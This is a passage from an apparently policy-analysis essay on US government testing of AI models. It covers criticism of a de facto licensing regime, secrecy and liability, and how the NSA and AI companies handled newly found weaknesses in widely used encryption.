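These critics give good reasons to distrust official discretion, but it doesn't follow that officials should know less. The government's ignorance did not protect Anthropic, because officials acted on a report from another company. An accurate written finding that a judge could review might have protected it. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a congressional power to override restrictions. Running the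 same tests on every company's comparable models would also help, because a company could then show that officials had punished it for something they tolerated in a competitor.

#### Licensing without a licensing law

The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but critics on the right and left think the administration has created one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in which nobody knows the requirements. In an August article, Londoño, of the Cato Institute, warned that the secret testing framework could become as prescriptive as a licensing regime. Although the system is supposed to be voluntary, Lutnick said when the controls ended that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude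 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. According to VandeHei, the administration had also rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but did not name the models or explain the decisions.

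This is the most serious of the four drawbacks, because the information and the pressure are hard to separate. A developer that lets officials test its model also gives them an occasion to ask for a delay, and after June it has reason to fear refusing. The pressure comes from export controls, which the government would have even if it tested nothing, though the legal basis for using them on a publicly available AI model may be weak. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to challenge that use in court, and Anthropic complied within hours.

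Some supporters of licensing disliked what happened in June. Transformer argued that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this version arbitrary because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Opponents of licensing could still want the same safeguards in the meantime: published criteria, written reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal. The tests would be less useful as a threat if the testers had no power to delay a release and the officials who did had to justify each delay separately.

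#### Secrecy

The secrecy of the testing framework also leaves liability unclear. Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for harm after the government had cleared its model, and nobody knows the answer. A hospital choosing software cannot find out what the clearance covered. Londoño concludes that having no framework would be better than having one that creates more uncertainty than it resolves.

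He is right that secrecy removes much of the public benefit, but some remains, because officials can act on a secret warning and a developer can fix a flaw that nobody else hears about. Secrecy does more damage by hiding mistakes. If outside researchers had seen the government's evidence in June, they could have compared Fable with other models over the weekend. Keeping secret only the details that would help an attacker, as Londoño proposes, would allow more such checks.

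### When publishing a finding would do harm

Sometimes the dangerous detail can't be separated from the discovery. In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to small teams in close contact with it. VandeHei reported that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent.

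A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but replacing the encryption that banks and hospitals use takes years. If someone published the method for breaking that encryption now, attackers could use it until the replacement was finished. They could also decrypt medical records and messages they had copied earlier, and no later upgrade would protect those copies.

The government's handling of this shows that officials can warn people without telling attackers what to do. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not reveal the method. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat and that the companies would move their own systems to the new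 encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

Here, information clearly changed decisions, and probably for the better. The case is weaker evidence that the government needs independent sources, because the companies found the weaknesses and reported them voluntarily. But outsiders don't have to rely entirely on the companies' word. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A second government's experts can therefore check a finding that is too dangerous to publish.

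Keeping a method secret is easier to justify than stopping the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure but opposes slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

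The best argument for a pause is that it would keep the companies from producing results that others could steal. Intelligence officials feared that China might take the companies' work and use it to break encryption, VandeHei reported. The value of a pause depends on how well the companies protect their research and how soon others would find the same weaknesses on their own. If foreign researchers are only months behind, a pause would keep those weaknesses hidden for a few months at most, and many organizations will need much longer to change their encryption. A pause would also keep American researchers from learning how serious the problem is.

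Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They cited Goldwasser's argument and said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, took the statement to mean that the companies were still running encryption tests. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all the companies had paused. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but that doesn't make Goldwasser's point about adversaries wrong.

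The NSA also has a stake in the matter, because it breaks codes as well as protecting American ones. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, suspects that AI will expose back doors the agency has hidden in encryption standards, according to *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He has offered no evidence that the new weaknesses are back doors, and the companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. But his suspicion has a historical basis, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had promoted a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which became part of a NIST standard. NIST stopped recommending the generator in 2014.

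Experts who answer to neither the NSA nor the companies could help with that problem. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a separate finding about lattices, the mathematical structures that some post-quantum encryption relies on. When the company published the finding, an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reported that it did not break any deployed standard in practice (Knodel, *How to Respond Not if but When*, 2026). Rumors of a catastrophe had already spread, and the panel's assessment gave people a reason to discount them. A similar panel, bound to secrecy until most systems have changed their encryption, could check whether the withheld weaknesses pose no immediate threat and whether the NSA's advice is sound.
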